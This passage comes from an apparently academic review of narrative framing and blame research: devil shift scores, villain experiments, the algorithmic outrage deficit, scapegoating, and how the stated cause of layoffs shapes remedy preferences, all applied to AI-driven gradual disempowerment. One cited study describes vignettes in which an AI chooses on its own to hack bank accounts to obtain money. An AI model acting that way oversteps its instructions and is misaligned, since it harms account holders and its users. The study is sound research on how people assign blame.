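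One weakness of the score is that it ignores how many heroes and villains a document names in total. After President Trump issued an order against sanctuary jurisdictions in January 2017, opponents of these jurisdictions named about half as many villains per document (2.9, down from 5.5). Their devil shift did not change significantly, because they also named fewer heroes, though only ten of their documents came after the order.

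A more serious problem is that the formula doesn't measure exaggeration, which is what the devil shift originally meant. A report that correctly identifies three wrongdoers gets the same score as one that invents them. Some NPF researchers have pointed out that the score also leaves out power. To show that a campaigner had exaggerated the malice or influence of AI companies, a researcher would need an independent estimate of both. A strongly negative score for a text about those companies is therefore not evidence that the text is unfair.

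Researchers also disagree about who uses the devil shift. An early NPF study of a dispute over wind energy in Massachusetts found that mostly the losing side used it, which suggested that groups attack opponents when they need to draw in new supporters. Later work on fracking (fracturing rock with high-pressure fluid to extract oil and gas) found that a group's position on the policy predicted its choice of characters better than whether it was winning did. The sanctuary results agree with the later work, since Trump's order put one side ahead without changing either side's score.

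Because the devil shift leaves out victims, Smith-Walter and colleagues proposed another score, the solidarity shift, which compares the number of victims with the number of heroes and villains combined. An account of gradual disempowerment that described only the people losing influence would score +1, the maximum. Their first results are puzzling because they report a higher average for opponents of sanctuary policies (0.61) than for supporters (0.51), although by their own counts supporters named nearly twice as many victims and fewer heroes and villains combined.

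### Heroic, blaming and victimizing frames

Two articles can both cast climate activists as heroes and the government as the villain, but one may mainly praise the activists while the other mainly attacks the government. Otmakhova and Frermann therefore record which character a text concentrates on. They call a frame heroic if it focuses on the hero, blaming if on the villain, and victimizing if on the victim.

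Coders analysed 100 American news articles on climate change, published between 2017 and 2019. They first listed the candidates for each role and chose at most one main character per role. They then replaced names with general categories, such as "government" or "science experts", to compare articles about different people. To find each article's focus, they looked at which character came first and which got the most space. They also noted whether the article promoted or opposed a resolution of the problem, and which broad cultural outlook it appealed to.

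For example, one article argued that animals were coping well with higher temperatures. The coders recorded climate-sceptic scientists as the hero and environmental activists as the villain. They recorded no victim, because the writer thought the animals had benefited. Since most of the text described the sceptics' research, they coded the frame as heroic. Many readers would consider the article's message harmful, but the codes only describe how a text treats its characters.

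Coders agreed least about villains. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored 0.81 for victims, 0.76 for heroes and 0.67 for villains. Even 0.67 is fairly good agreement, but the subject was one whose usual villains are familiar. Coders would probably find the villain harder to identify in texts about gradual disempowerment, where the writer may not have decided whether anyone is to blame.

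Researchers have begun to study AI policy in similar terms. *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the German research institute CAIS, summarises work by Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer on the Parliament's documents from 2020 to 2024, when it debated and adopted the European Union's AI Act. The Parliament's narratives centred on heroes and beneficiaries, and on a belief that coordinated regulation could govern AI effectively. They barely changed when ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

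The Parliament thus adopted a major law while describing AI largely through actors it approved of. This doesn't show that positive stories helped pass the law, because there was no comparable parliament that told stories about villains. The stability of the narratives may be the more important finding for gradual disempowerment. If the most talked-about AI product in years did not change how legislators described the technology, a slow harm that is still mostly in the future is unlikely to do so on its own.

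### Do villains change people's minds?

Content analysis can show which characters people use but not whether those characters affect readers' opinions. Researchers test that with experiments, giving randomly chosen groups different texts and then comparing the groups' opinions.

In April 2009 Jones gave about 1,500 American adults one of four texts on climate change. One was a plain list of facts. The others placed the same facts in stories of about 800 words, which shared a setting, a plot about stalled progress and an implied victim, namely the reader and society. Only the remedy and the casting of three real organisations differed:

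| Hero | Remedy the hero proposed | Villains |
|---|---|---|
| Cato Institute, a free-market think tank | Cap and trade (a market in permits to emit carbon) | Club of Rome, Ecodefense |
| Club of Rome, an international group that favours expert planning | Nuclear energy | Cato Institute, Ecodefense |
| Ecodefense, a radical environmental group | Renewable energy | Club of Rome, Cato Institute |

The stories changed how readers felt about the characters more than their opinions about climate change. On a scale from 0 to 10, readers rated the heroes 0.6 to 1.2 points higher than people who had seen only the list, and the villains 1.3 to 1.8 points lower. Only the Ecodefense story made readers feel more personally at risk, by 0.3 points, and none of the stories changed how dangerous they thought climate change was for society. The stories that recommended cap and trade and renewable energy raised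 support for them by about 0.8 and 0.4 points, but the nuclear story did not change support for nuclear energy.

Jones nevertheless concluded that stories persuade mainly through their heroes. Within each group, readers who liked the hero more also saw greater risks from climate change to themselves and to society, and gave more support to the hero's remedy. This was true in all nine comparisons. Feelings about villains had few consistent links with opinions, and some ran in the wrong direction. Jones and two colleagues later found similar results for heroes in Norway.

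The conclusion goes further than the experiment allows. Jones assigned the stories at random, but readers decided for themselves how much they liked the hero, and people who already favoured renewable energy may have liked Ecodefense for that reason. Jones adjusted for ideology, cultural outlook and knowledge of climate change, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Readers who liked Ecodefense were more favourable to renewable energy even in the two stories that cast it as a villain, which suggests that, at least for this group, the link depends on the group itself rather than its role in the story. Random assignment does allow a firm conclusion about how the stories affected readers' ratings of the characters, and they changed the ratings of villains more than those of heroes.

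Villains mattered more in a later experiment with a similar design. Zanocco, Song and Jones (2018), in *Fracking Bad Guys*, surveyed 1,145 people in Oregon and Arkansas about fracking. One group read a list of facts, and three others read stories written for different cultural outlooks. The stories had no direct effect on people's views of fracking policy, but they influenced those views indirectly by changing how readers felt about the villains. Zanocco, Song and Jones had reported at a 2017 conference that only the characters cast as villains drew a significantly different reaction.

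A story can have an indirect effect but no direct one if it moves readers in opposite directions. Suppose that a story makes some readers angry with a drilling company, and they come to favour stricter rules. Other readers dislike seeing the company attacked and become less supportive of such rules. The average stays the same although the villain has affected both groups. Zanocco and his co-authors suspected competing effects of this sort, but their result has the same weakness as Jones's. They did not randomly assign people's feelings about the villain, so some other attitude could have produced both the dislike of the villain and the policy view.

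*Lost in Translation* (Peterson, Zanocco and Smith-Walter, 2022) found that two stories about COVID-19 had no statistically significant effect on support for a policy. The study surveyed 1,000 American adults in November 2020. One group read a one-sentence "fear" story: "The COVID-19 pandemic is a major problem that has hurt many people." Another read a "hope" story about officials, medical professionals and communities working together, and a third read neither. Everyone then rated the importance of official advice on social distancing from 1 to 7. Compared with the third group, the fear story raised the rating by 0.14 points and the hope story by 0.01.

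This result shows little about villains, because neither story had a human one. Ratings also had little room to rise, since the average was already 5.8 and most people had firm opinions about the pandemic by then. The study is more useful as a reason for caution about the other studies. People who agreed more with the fear story rated the advice as more important, by almost half a point for each step on the six-point agreement scale, but reading the story had no effect. If Peterson and colleagues had looked only at agreement, they might have concluded that the story was persuasive.

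A newer experiment on fracking, *Fractured Feelings* (Peterson, Deveraux and Pierce, 2025), did find effects on opinion. It compared a text about fracking's economic and environmental benefits with one about contaminated drinking water and earthquakes. The text about benefits raised support for fracking and the text about risks lowered it. Only the text about risks increased support for a moratorium. Feelings towards oil and gas companies, including anger and fear, accounted for part of these effects. The texts focused on benefits and dangers, so some readers may have supplied the villain themselves. That would be harder with gradual disempowerment, because the public has no single industry to hold responsible for it.

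Two other experiments varied the type of cause. In one, on restoring bison to public land, stories about villains who did harm intentionally were more persuasive than stories of mechanical harm, at least in the short term. In the other, *Public Support for Campaign Finance Reform*, Jorgensen, Song and Jones (2018) found that a mechanical cause won more support than an intentional one for proposals to fund election campaigns with public money, particularly among people who knew a lot about politics. Jorgensen and colleagues later advised reformers, in an article for the Brennan Center for Justice, to stress structural defects over corrupt intent. Campaign finance resembles gradual disempowerment in some ways, since politicians must raise money to compete whether or not they like the system. But Americans already know the problems with campaign finance well, and an explanation that works with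 well-informed readers may not work with people who have never heard of the harm.

The experiments show that a short story can make people think worse of whoever it casts as the villain. They provide much weaker evidence that this dislike produces support for a remedy, and none that a remedy needs a villain to win support. The studies by Jones and by Zanocco and colleagues compared lists of facts with complete stories, which differed from the lists in several ways at once, and the COVID-19 stories had no human villain to remove. A direct test would give two groups the same account of a harm and the same remedy, but name a villain to only one group. The experiments also measured opinions straight after a single reading, and did not test whether a villain attracts public attention or helps a measure through a legislature.

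### Coding a story of gradual disempowerment

The following invented passage tells the chain from automation to lost taxes to a less responsive state in the style of a short opinion piece:

> AI systems will soon do most office work more cheaply than people. A firm that keeps its staff will lose customers to rivals that automate, so firms will cut jobs even where managers would rather not. Governments will collect less tax from wages and more from AI profits, and will have less reason to listen to citizens. Governments should tax AI revenues and share the money with the public while voters can still insist on it.

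It easily meets the minimum definition. The setting is an economy in which AI is cheaper than office staff and the state still depends on taxes from wages. The plot is a story of decline and the moral is a tax, but the characters are harder to code.

| Role | Candidates | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Office staff, citizens | Shared: many of them are also the customers who reward automation |
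| Villain | Firms, governments, competition | Empty, abstract or shared, depending on the coder |
| Hero | Governments | Shared: they are also the ones who stop listening |

The victims are the easiest to identify, but they also play a part in the harm. A clerk who loses a job to AI may have chosen a cheaper, automated insurer the year before, and may own shares in it through a pension fund. The sanctuary documents could place the people harmed and the people to blame in different groups.

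One coder might enter the firms as the villain, since they cut the jobs. Another might leave the role empty because the writer excuses the firms in the same sentence. A third might choose competition, much as Otmakhova and Frermann coded the pandemic as a villain. The AI systems do the work that displaces people, but the passage doesn't suggest that they mean any harm. Readers may still blame them, but whether they do is a psychological question that the coding can't answer.

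These decisions can reverse the sign of the devil shift score. With governments as the hero and no villain, the passage scores +1, a perfect angel shift. If a coder adds firms and governments as villains, the score falls to −0.33, and adding competition lowers it to −0.5. Without its last sentence, the passage would have no hero. A coder who also saw no villain could not calculate a score, because the formula would divide by zero.

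Coders could also disagree about the frame. Firms appear early and take up much of the text, so a coder who considers them villains would probably call the frame blaming. A coder who sees no villain would more likely choose victimizing, since most of the rest is about the loss of jobs and influence. Both could follow Otmakhova and Frermann's instructions carefully and still disagree, because the passage doesn't make clear whether the firms are at fault.

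The cause is also hard to code, because NPF researchers have borrowed Stone's accidental, mechanical, inadvertent and intentional causes but not her complex cause, which suits gradual disempowerment best. A coder would have to call the decline inadvertent or mechanical, and either label would hide the passage's main claim that no one controls the process. Researchers who applied the standard categories to many such texts could report that the writers blamed carelessness when they had blamed no one.

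Adding a sentence about a named company that pays lobbyists to defeat the tax would make the same passage simple to code. It would then have an identifiable villain, and the strict coder's score would drop from +1 to 0. But the company would be responsible only for blocking the remedy, and governments would still be both the hero and the ones who stop listening.

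## How people assign blame when a machine or a system does the harm

Coding a text shows whom the writer blames, but readers may assign blame differently. Psychologists study how people assign blame by giving them short invented stories, such as one about a car crash or a biased hiring process, and asking who was responsible. In some of these experiments, people were less angry at a machine than at a human who had done the same thing. In others, people who lacked an explanation for a harm put more blame on a powerful enemy. Gradual disempowerment involves machines and is hard to explain, so either reaction is possible.

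### From a bad event to blame

Suppose an insurer's AI system wrongly refuses to pay for a patient's operation. An observer first notices that something bad has happened. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) point out that any anger at this stage is about the event itself, because the observer doesn't yet know who, if anyone, is at fault. The observer then looks for a cause, partly because an explanation restores a sense of coherence and control.

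Once people have identified an agent who caused a harm, they consider the agent's intent. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the path model of blame, in which people ask about the agent's reasons if the harm was intentional. If it was unintentional, they ask whether the agent had a duty to prevent it and could have done so. A bad motive tends to provoke outrage, which makes people want to punish. Legal liability is separate from outrage, since an observer may feel none toward a careless driver and still think the driver should pay for the damage.

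In gradual disempowerment, individual firms tend to escape blame on the questions of duty and ability, because a firm that automates has no recognised duty to protect the state's tax base and could not protect it alone.

The psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner argued that moral judgement relies on a template with two roles, an agent who acts deliberately and a victim who suffers. When people see only one of the two, they tend to supply the other. In one of their experiments, people read about a family who drowned in a flood while picnicking. Readers were more inclined to hold God responsible when the story gave no human cause than when a dam worker had caused the flood.

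The agent and victim account implies that suffering without an obvious culprit prompts people to look for one. It also points to a difficulty with gradual disempowerment, because the template needs somebody who visibly suffers, and a slow loss of political influence may hurt nobody in particular for years. AI systems are awkward agents too. People tend to think that machines can plan to some extent but can hardly feel anything, so they may see a machine as the cause of a harm without seeing any ill will behind it. (Some psychologists reject the template as a general theory of morality, because people also condemn acts that seem to have no victim.)

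### Choosing the most blameworthy cause

People may also decide what caused a harm by asking who behaved worst. In *Culpable Causation*, Alicke (1992) gave 174 students a story about John, who was speeding home when he hit another car and injured its driver. In one version John wanted to hide an anniversary present from his parents, and in the other a vial of cocaine. His driving was the same in both. Of the 87 students who read about the present, 43 named John as the primary cause of the accident, compared with 69 of the 87 who read about the cocaine.

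The accident always had a second cause: spilled oil, a branch covering a stop sign, or another driver who ignored the sign. When the other driver was also at fault, 8 of 29 students named John as the main cause if he was hiding the present, but 17 of 29 did if he was hiding cocaine. Culpable causation is the tendency to pick the most blameworthy of several real causes as the main one.

The effect has limits. On a scale from 0 to 10, the cocaine raised ratings of John as a cause only from 5.7 to 6.5, and it did not significantly change how much compensation students awarded. In another of Alicke's experiments, people also considered ordinary causal questions, such as whether the harm would have happened without the act.

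Alicke borrowed from the philosopher Joel Feinberg three reasons people single out a cause. The cause may help them understand the event (a "lantern"), let them change the outcome (a "handle"), or show who is at fault (a "stain"). In the chain from automation to a less responsive state, competition might best explain the outcome and tax rules might offer the best way to change it, while the blame would fall on a company that lobbied against the tax. If culpable causation applies, the public will tend to call that company the main cause, even if competition or tax rules contributed more.

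### Why a biased algorithm provokes less outrage

Amazon once developed a recruitment algorithm that marked down applications containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Amazon scrapped the algorithm amid public anger, although the company said it had never used it. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues suspected that people would have been angrier at a human recruiter who did the same. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, they called this difference the algorithmic outrage deficit and tested for it in eight studies.

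Most participants read about a technology firm that hired almost no women because its application screener rated women lower than men. The screener was a human recruitment specialist for some participants and an algorithm for others. The table gives the number of participants after exclusions, with the score for the algorithm first unless otherwise noted. Scores run from 0 to 100 except in studies 5 and 6, where they run from 1 to 7.

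| Study | People | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 230 Americans | Prejudiced motive | 54 against 72 (*d* = 0.69) |
| 2 | 770 Americans | Outrage at the discrimination | 61 against 73 (*d* = 0.42) |
| 3 | 458 Americans | Outrage at the company | 65 against 60, not a significant difference |
| 4 | 211 Americans | Negative view of the company | 54 against 60 (partial η² = 0.028) |
| 5 | 155 Norwegian technology workers | Outrage | 6.16 against 6.60 (*d* = 0.34) |
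| 6 | 783 people in the US and Canada | Outrage | 5.52 against 5.85 (*d* = 0.28) |
| 7 | 737 Americans | Outrage at a humanlike or a machinelike algorithm | 52 for both |
| 8 | 225 men in the US and Canada | Company's liability for intentional discrimination | 49 against 67 (*d* = 0.61) |

Cohen's *d* is the gap between two averages, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Partial η² is roughly the share of the variation in answers that one factor explains, after allowing for the other factors in the analysis.

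Bigman and colleagues think people are less outraged because they don't believe an algorithm dislikes women. In study 2, the difference in perceived prejudice statistically accounted for the whole difference in outrage. They tested this more directly in study 6 by describing to some readers the company that programmed the algorithm. One group read that men had founded and managed the company, that 95 per cent of its programmers were men, and that it paid women less and was a hostile place for them to work. Outrage in this group was 5.83, almost identical to the level for a human recruiter. It was 4.96 in a group that read about a company run by women with equal pay (*d* = 0.79 between the two groups).

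The explanation is probably incomplete. Readers in study 6 may simply have been angry at a sexist company, whatever they thought of its algorithm. In study 7, describing the algorithm as humanlike made people think it was more prejudiced, but it did not make them angrier. Bigman and colleagues suggest that people may also be more forgiving towards a machine that resembles a person.

The effect looks real but fairly small. In studies 2 and 6, the first batch of participants showed no significant difference in outrage, so the researchers registered a plan to recruit more people, and the difference then appeared. Five further experiments also found it, with effect sizes (*d*) from 0.26 to 0.80. The smallest came from by far the largest sample, about 1,500 people chosen to resemble the British population. Ignorance of the technology doesn't seem to explain the effect, because the deficit was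 larger among the Norwegian workers who said they knew more about AI.

The results for companies are less consistent. In study 3, people disliked the company more for using an algorithm before they heard about any discrimination. News of the discrimination then increased their outrage less than it did when the company used a human recruiter, but they ended up about equally outraged in both cases. Study 8 found a clear reduction in liability, but participants were asked specifically about intentional discrimination, which requires a prejudiced motive. Some may have applied that definition and still been willing to make the company pay for negligence.

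### Where the blame goes instead

Later research suggests that organisations can't count on avoiding blame by using an algorithm. In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands, who held public bodies no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by staff. They assigned more responsibility when the public body had developed the algorithm itself, so a government might escape some blame by buying one from a supplier. According to *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), people blamed an AI system's developer and user more when the treatment was unfair, but their blame for the system barely changed.

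Companies may attract more blame when they knowingly choose a biased system. In *Is It Fair to be Accurate*, Vancompernolle Vromman, Hericher and colleagues (2026) told 113 people in Britain about a firm choosing between two hiring algorithms, one more accurate but biased towards men, the other fairer but less accurate. Participants' anger, contempt and disgust averaged 2.6 on a seven-point scale when the firm chose the biased algorithm and 1.7 when it chose the fairer one (*d* = 0.60). Both averages were low, and the study had no human recruiter for comparison, but the results suggest that people judge the choice of a system as well as what the system does.

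People can put a good deal of blame on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, used stories in which an AI stole money by hacking bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, people rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, they rated the AI's blame at 74 and the user's at 50. They blamed a human in the AI's position more, giving 94 to a person who decided to hack the accounts after an AI asked for money.

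Carro and Lagnado then added the AI's developer to the stories. In one version the developer had skipped safety tests, and in another it had ignored the test results to release the product before its competitors. Participants judged the developer similarly in both versions, and saw it as a major cause although it was far removed from the theft. When the AI had chosen to hack, adding a negligent developer clearly reduced the blame on the user but hardly affected the blame on the AI. Competitive pressure did not obviously excuse the developer, though no version showed a developer ignoring test results without competitors to beat.

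People who work alongside an AI system may also take on some of its share of the blame. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 people, using stories about errors and misconduct in a bank's lending team. Participants held the human employee more responsible when the employee's teammate was an AI system than when it was another person (*d* between 0.24 and 0.71), even when they had to imagine being that employee. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to a belief that AI systems have less freedom to act on their own. They did not register the studies in advance, and the findings may not apply to a change across a whole economy, where observers may have no nearby human to blame.

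Victims can end up with part of the blame too. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. About 36 per cent assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't be at fault in court, and asked everyone to divide the fault again. The AI's share moved to its user or the victim in 27 to 73 per cent of the cases where people had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation. If people reacted similarly to job losses, they might blame displaced workers for failing to retrain.

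### Blaming an enemy to regain control

*A Dual-Motive Model of Scapegoating*, a 2012 paper by Rothschild, Landau and colleagues, defines scapegoating as blaming a person or group too much for a harm that has other important causes. Its three experiments tested two motives. People who feel partly responsible for a harm may blame others to relieve their guilt, and people who can't explain or control a harm may blame others because an enemy is easier to understand and oppose than a chaotic process. The target has to look powerful and malicious enough to have caused the harm.

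The first experiment involved 114 people on an American university campus. Some answered questions that reminded them of their own habits that damage the environment, such as driving when they could walk. Others read that environmental damage came from unknown sources, and the rest answered unrelated questions. Everyone then rated how much blame and punishment oil companies deserved, on a scale from 1 to 6. The average rating was 3.9 among people who answered unrelated questions, 4.5 among those reminded of their own habits and 4.7 among those told that the sources were unknown.

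In a second experiment, with 61 students, researchers tried to remove the motives. Each student read that climate change was mainly the fault of young Americans like themselves, that it was mainly the fault of middle-aged Americans, or that scientists could not explain it. Half then wrote about something in their lives that they fully controlled, and half about what made them good people. Among students who had read that scientists could not explain climate change, blame for international corporations averaged 4.4 for those who wrote about being good and 2.9 for those who wrote about control. Among students who had read that their own generation was at fault, it averaged 2.9 for those who wrote about being good and 4.2 for those who wrote about control.

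In the third experiment, 64 students considered either oil companies or the Amish, a religious community that avoids much modern technology, as contributors to climate change. Students who had read that the cause was unknown felt more in control of their lives after considering oil companies (4.8 out of 6) than after considering the Amish (4.1). Contrary to the theory, they also felt guiltier. Among students who had read that their own generation was responsible, considering oil companies reduced guilt, and with it their willingness to help limit climate change.

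The evidence is suggestive but thin, since the second experiment had only about ten students in each group and the third about sixteen. Rothschild and colleagues also measured only whether people blamed oil companies more. Because oil companies do contribute to climate change, an increase in blame wouldn't show that people blamed them more than they deserved.

Climate change resembles gradual disempowerment more closely than a biased hiring decision does, because it too is slow and very many people contribute to it. Gradual disempowerment could also give people both motives that Rothschild and colleagues studied. It is a loss of control by definition, and people who use AI at work or buy from automated companies may suspect that they are contributing to it. A later paper by Rothschild, Landau and colleagues, *Displacing blame over the ingroup's harming of a disadvantaged group*, applied the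 guilt motive to the hardship of working-class Americans, with illegal immigrants as the possible scapegoat. Anger about economic insecurity can therefore be directed at people who have nothing to do with automation.

### When people excuse the machine and when they look for an enemy

The experiments on the outrage deficit and scapegoating put people in different situations, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict. Bigman and colleagues' participants read about harm to other people and exactly how it had happened, so they had no need to search for a cause and little reason to feel threatened. Rothschild and colleagues made people feel guilty or helpless and then offered them a powerful target to blame.

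People are therefore most likely to feel muted outrage when a machine makes an identifiable decision about somebody else and the explanation is complete. They are more likely to scapegoat when the harm threatens them, the explanation is missing or unwelcome, and there is a powerful actor to blame. The same person could do both at different times. A clerk might feel little anger at a report that an AI system had wrongly refused benefits to strangers, then later lose a job, get no useful answer from any official, and conclude that AI companies had planned it all. No experiment has followed people through such a sequence.

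The two reactions can also have different targets. A person may feel little anger at an algorithm, which has no motives to resent, but a great deal at the company that profits from it.

Stories about hiring also contain almost everything people need to assign blame. Discrimination is a recognised wrong, the victims are easy to identify, and an audit has traced the harm to one stage of one firm's process. In gradual disempowerment, by contrast, most of the steps are legal, and the harm is spread over nearly everyone, including many who contribute to it. Readers can compare a biased algorithm with a biased recruiter, but they have no familiar human offender to compare with an economy that needs fewer people.

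The hiring studies may underestimate the outrage when a company replaces a department with AI. In those studies an algorithm made the harmful decision, but a manager decides to replace a department, and people can easily suspect a manager of greed. The outrage deficit should apply more to decisions that AI systems take over, such as who receives a benefit or whose complaint gets an answer.

Adding contributors, by contrast, can reduce the blame a person receives. When Carro and Lagnado described their AI system as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out, blame for the user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28, even though people did not have to divide a fixed amount of blame between the parties. A harm with thousands of contributors might leave each of them with very little blame, unless one stands out as worse than the rest.

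Explaining the wider system doesn't reliably make people angrier. Lima and Zou (2025) told some of their 716 participants about systemic injustice in past hiring decisions. People from historically advantaged groups became more negative about discriminatory algorithms, but people from disadvantaged groups became more positive about them.

Gradual change also gives people time to get used to a harm, which an experiment lasting a few minutes can't capture. Bigman and colleagues note that people generally judge common behaviour less harshly than rare behaviour. Each company that replaces its staff may therefore make the next one easier to excuse.

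## How the named cause changes the remedy people want

Researchers can use job loss to test whether naming a culprit changes what people want from government. They describe the same layoffs to everyone, change only the stated reason, and compare the remedies people choose. Layoffs also start the chain from automation to lost tax revenue to a less responsive state, but the experiments don't cover the later steps.

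### One factory, six causes

Di Tella and Rodrik (2020), in *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, ran an experiment of this kind in the summer of 2018. They recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small paid tasks, and paid them a dollar each. They excluded the fastest tenth of respondents and anyone who admitted not paying attention, which left 5,685 people. The sample was younger and better educated than the American population.

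Participants read an invented news story about a garment plant in a town called Creekstown. In six versions, the plant was facing closure and 900 jobs were at risk. An employee said many workers would become unemployed and the rest would have to take lower-paying jobs. Only the company's explanation differed: new labour-saving technology, falling demand for the plant's products, mistakes by managers, or outsourcing to France or Cambodia. One of the two Cambodia versions added that labour abuses such as child labour can be common in developing countries. A control group read about the plant's plans for the year, with no mention of job losses.

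Everyone then chose whether the federal government should do nothing, give financial help to workers who lost their jobs (such as unemployment pay or retraining), or restrict garment imports. In the control group, 21 per cent chose doing nothing, 68 per cent financial help and 10 per cent import restrictions. The table gives the approximate change from those figures, in percentage points.

| Reason for the layoffs | Do nothing | Financial help | Import restrictions |
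|---|---|---|---|
| New technology | −9 | +3 | +6 |
| Falling demand | −9 | +2 | +7 |
| Bad management | −7 | +6 | +1 |
| Outsourcing to France | −9 | −4 | +14 |
| Outsourcing to Cambodia | −13 | −7 | +21 |
| Outsourcing to Cambodia, with labour abuses | −12 | −7 | +20 |

Di Tella and Rodrik report the changes for import restrictions directly. The other two columns follow from their persuasion rates, which measure how many of the people who did not already favour a response came to favour it:

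persuasion rate = (share after the story − share in the control group) / (1 − share in the control group)

For example, the story about bad management had a persuasion rate of 18 per cent for financial help. About 32 per cent of the control group had not chosen financial help, so the story raised support by roughly 0.18 × 32, or 6 percentage points.

Naming outsourcing to Cambodia as the cause tripled support for import restrictions, from 10 to 31 per cent, and reduced support for financial help. Naming technology also increased support for import restrictions, even though imports had not caused the job losses. Bad management was the only cause that increased support for financial help by a statistically significant amount, and the only one that did not significantly increase support for import restrictions.

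Di Tella and Rodrik's explanation is that import restrictions help the employer as well as the workers, and people did not want to reward managers whose mistakes had put others out of work. If they are right, people may reject a remedy because it would benefit those they blame. People who blamed AI companies for layoffs might reject a scheme that paid those companies to retrain workers, even if it worked.

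### More action or a different remedy?

The managers are the clearest culprits in the Creekstown story, since their own mistakes closed the plant (an inadvertent cause in Stone's typology). But the bad-management story reduced support for doing nothing slightly less than the technology story did, the opposite of what would happen if a culprit made people want more action.

Across the six causes, the change in support varied by about 6 points for doing nothing, about 13 for financial help, and about 20 for import restrictions. In this experiment, the named cause affected which action people wanted more than whether they wanted any.

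The design exaggerates this somewhat. Participants could choose only one response, so any gain for import restrictions had to come from the other two. They also had no option that targeted the managers or the machines, such as a fine or a limit on automation, so those who were angry at the managers could express it only by not choosing import restrictions.

The sentence about child labour made the foreign employer look worse but did not increase support for import restrictions on average. It seemed to raise support among people who had backed Hillary Clinton in 2016 and lower it among Donald Trump's supporters, but this difference was at best borderline statistically significant. By contrast, replacing the word "France" with "Cambodia" raised support by about 6 points. Participants may already have assumed that working conditions in Cambodia were poor, in which case they learned nothing new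 from the extra sentence.

Di Tella and Rodrik argue in *The protectionist instinct* that chauvinism probably doesn't explain the gap between the two countries, because if it did, people should react at least as strongly to losing jobs to a rich rival. That isn't entirely convincing, since prejudice can be stronger against people in poorer countries. The experiment can't separate prejudice from a belief that competition with very low wages is unfair.

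Political loyalties also affected how strongly people reacted. The outsourcing stories raised support for import restrictions by 33 points among Trump supporters and 9 points among Clinton supporters. Even so, Clinton supporters who read about outsourcing were as protectionist as Trump supporters in the control group.

### Where the machines come from

Outsourcing replaces workers with other workers, usually foreign ones, while automation replaces them with machines, which Americans may think of as American. In *Why Populists Neglect Automation*, Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) varied separately whether workers or machines replaced the employees and whether the replacement was American or foreign. In the autumn of 2020, they gave 3,154 Americans an invented article about layoffs at a General Motors plant in Michigan. Depending on the version, the company was moving the jobs abroad, moving them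 to other American states, or installing technology developed either by American firms or by firms in Europe and Asia.

Participants rated their agreement with three government remedies on separate scales from 0 to 100: raising unemployment benefits, putting higher tariffs on imported cars, and limiting companies' ability to replace workers with automation. They could therefore support several remedies at once, which the Creekstown experiment had not allowed.

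Moving the jobs abroad raised total agreement by about 10 points out of a possible 300, compared with moving them to another state. Neither automation story differed significantly in total agreement from the move to another state. A foreign cause therefore increased the demand for action somewhat when people took the jobs, but not when machines did.

Chaudoin and Mangini were mainly interested in how people divided their support between the remedies. The table shows each remedy's estimated share of total agreement among people who took part in October.

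| Cause of the layoffs | Limits on automation | Tariffs | Unemployment benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| American technology | 28.2% | 32.3% | 39.5% |
| Foreign technology | 30.5% | 32.0% | 37.4% |
| Jobs moved to other states | 29.4% | 32.8% | 37.7% |
| Jobs moved abroad | 29.8% | 33.8% | 36.4% |

When the technology was foreign, people put more weight on limiting automation and less on benefits, although the machines did the same work. The differences are statistically significant but only about 2 points each.

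Chaudoin and Mangini explain the pattern with a mathematical model of economic nationalism, which they define as a preference for a self-sufficient country that exports more and imports less. In the model, a citizen chooses a mix of transfers to the losers and a policy that reduces the shock itself, such as a tariff or a limit on automation. The citizen cares about the incomes of winners and losers and, to a degree γ between 0 and 1, about the trade balance.

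If γ is 0, the citizen chooses the policy mix that achieves a preferred split of income at the lowest cost. A nationalist (γ above 0) values a tariff for more than the jobs it saves and so wants a higher one, which saves more jobs and reduces the need for transfers. A limit on American automation has the opposite effect because it hurts an industry in which the United States is strong, so a nationalist prefers to leave automation unrestricted and compensate the workers.

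The model implies that Americans would lean towards restricting AI if a Chinese system took their jobs, and towards benefits if an American system did. Gradual disempowerment would be equally serious in either case, so blaming a foreign system could build support for limits on foreign AI that would do little to reduce the danger.

The evidence for the model is not strong. One of its clearest predictions is that moving jobs abroad instead of to another state will increase the share of support that goes to tariffs, but there was no significant increase. Chaudoin and Mangini also suggest that their results reflect more than ignorance or misplaced blame, because the articles stated the cause clearly. But only 63 per cent of participants correctly identified the cause of the layoffs when asked at the end.

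### Automation without an accusation

Di Tella and Rodrik's control group read nothing about layoffs, so a comparison with that group combines the effect of job losses with the effect of their cause. In Ladreit's *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (2022), all 2,977 participants read about a food manufacturer that was cutting a fifth of its workforce. The sample matched the American population on characteristics such as age, income and education. Some participants read no explanation for the layoffs, while others read that the company would automate part of its production.

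Ladreit found that naming automation as the cause did not increase average support for government intervention, whether to help workers, tax and regulate firms, or restrict trade and immigration. Close to 75 per cent of respondents already supported retraining and financial help when automation was not named. The sample was large enough to detect an effect of 0.13 standard deviations, so the study is unlikely to have missed a large effect.

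People who read about the machines were more likely to think the company's decision was justified. This counts against the idea that people readily suspect a manager of greed when a company replaces staff with machines. Their reaction looks more like the muted outrage people show towards biased algorithms, even though managers plainly made this decision. People may also suspect worse of a company when it doesn't explain a layoff. Reading about automation made people more worried about American jobs in general, but not about their own.

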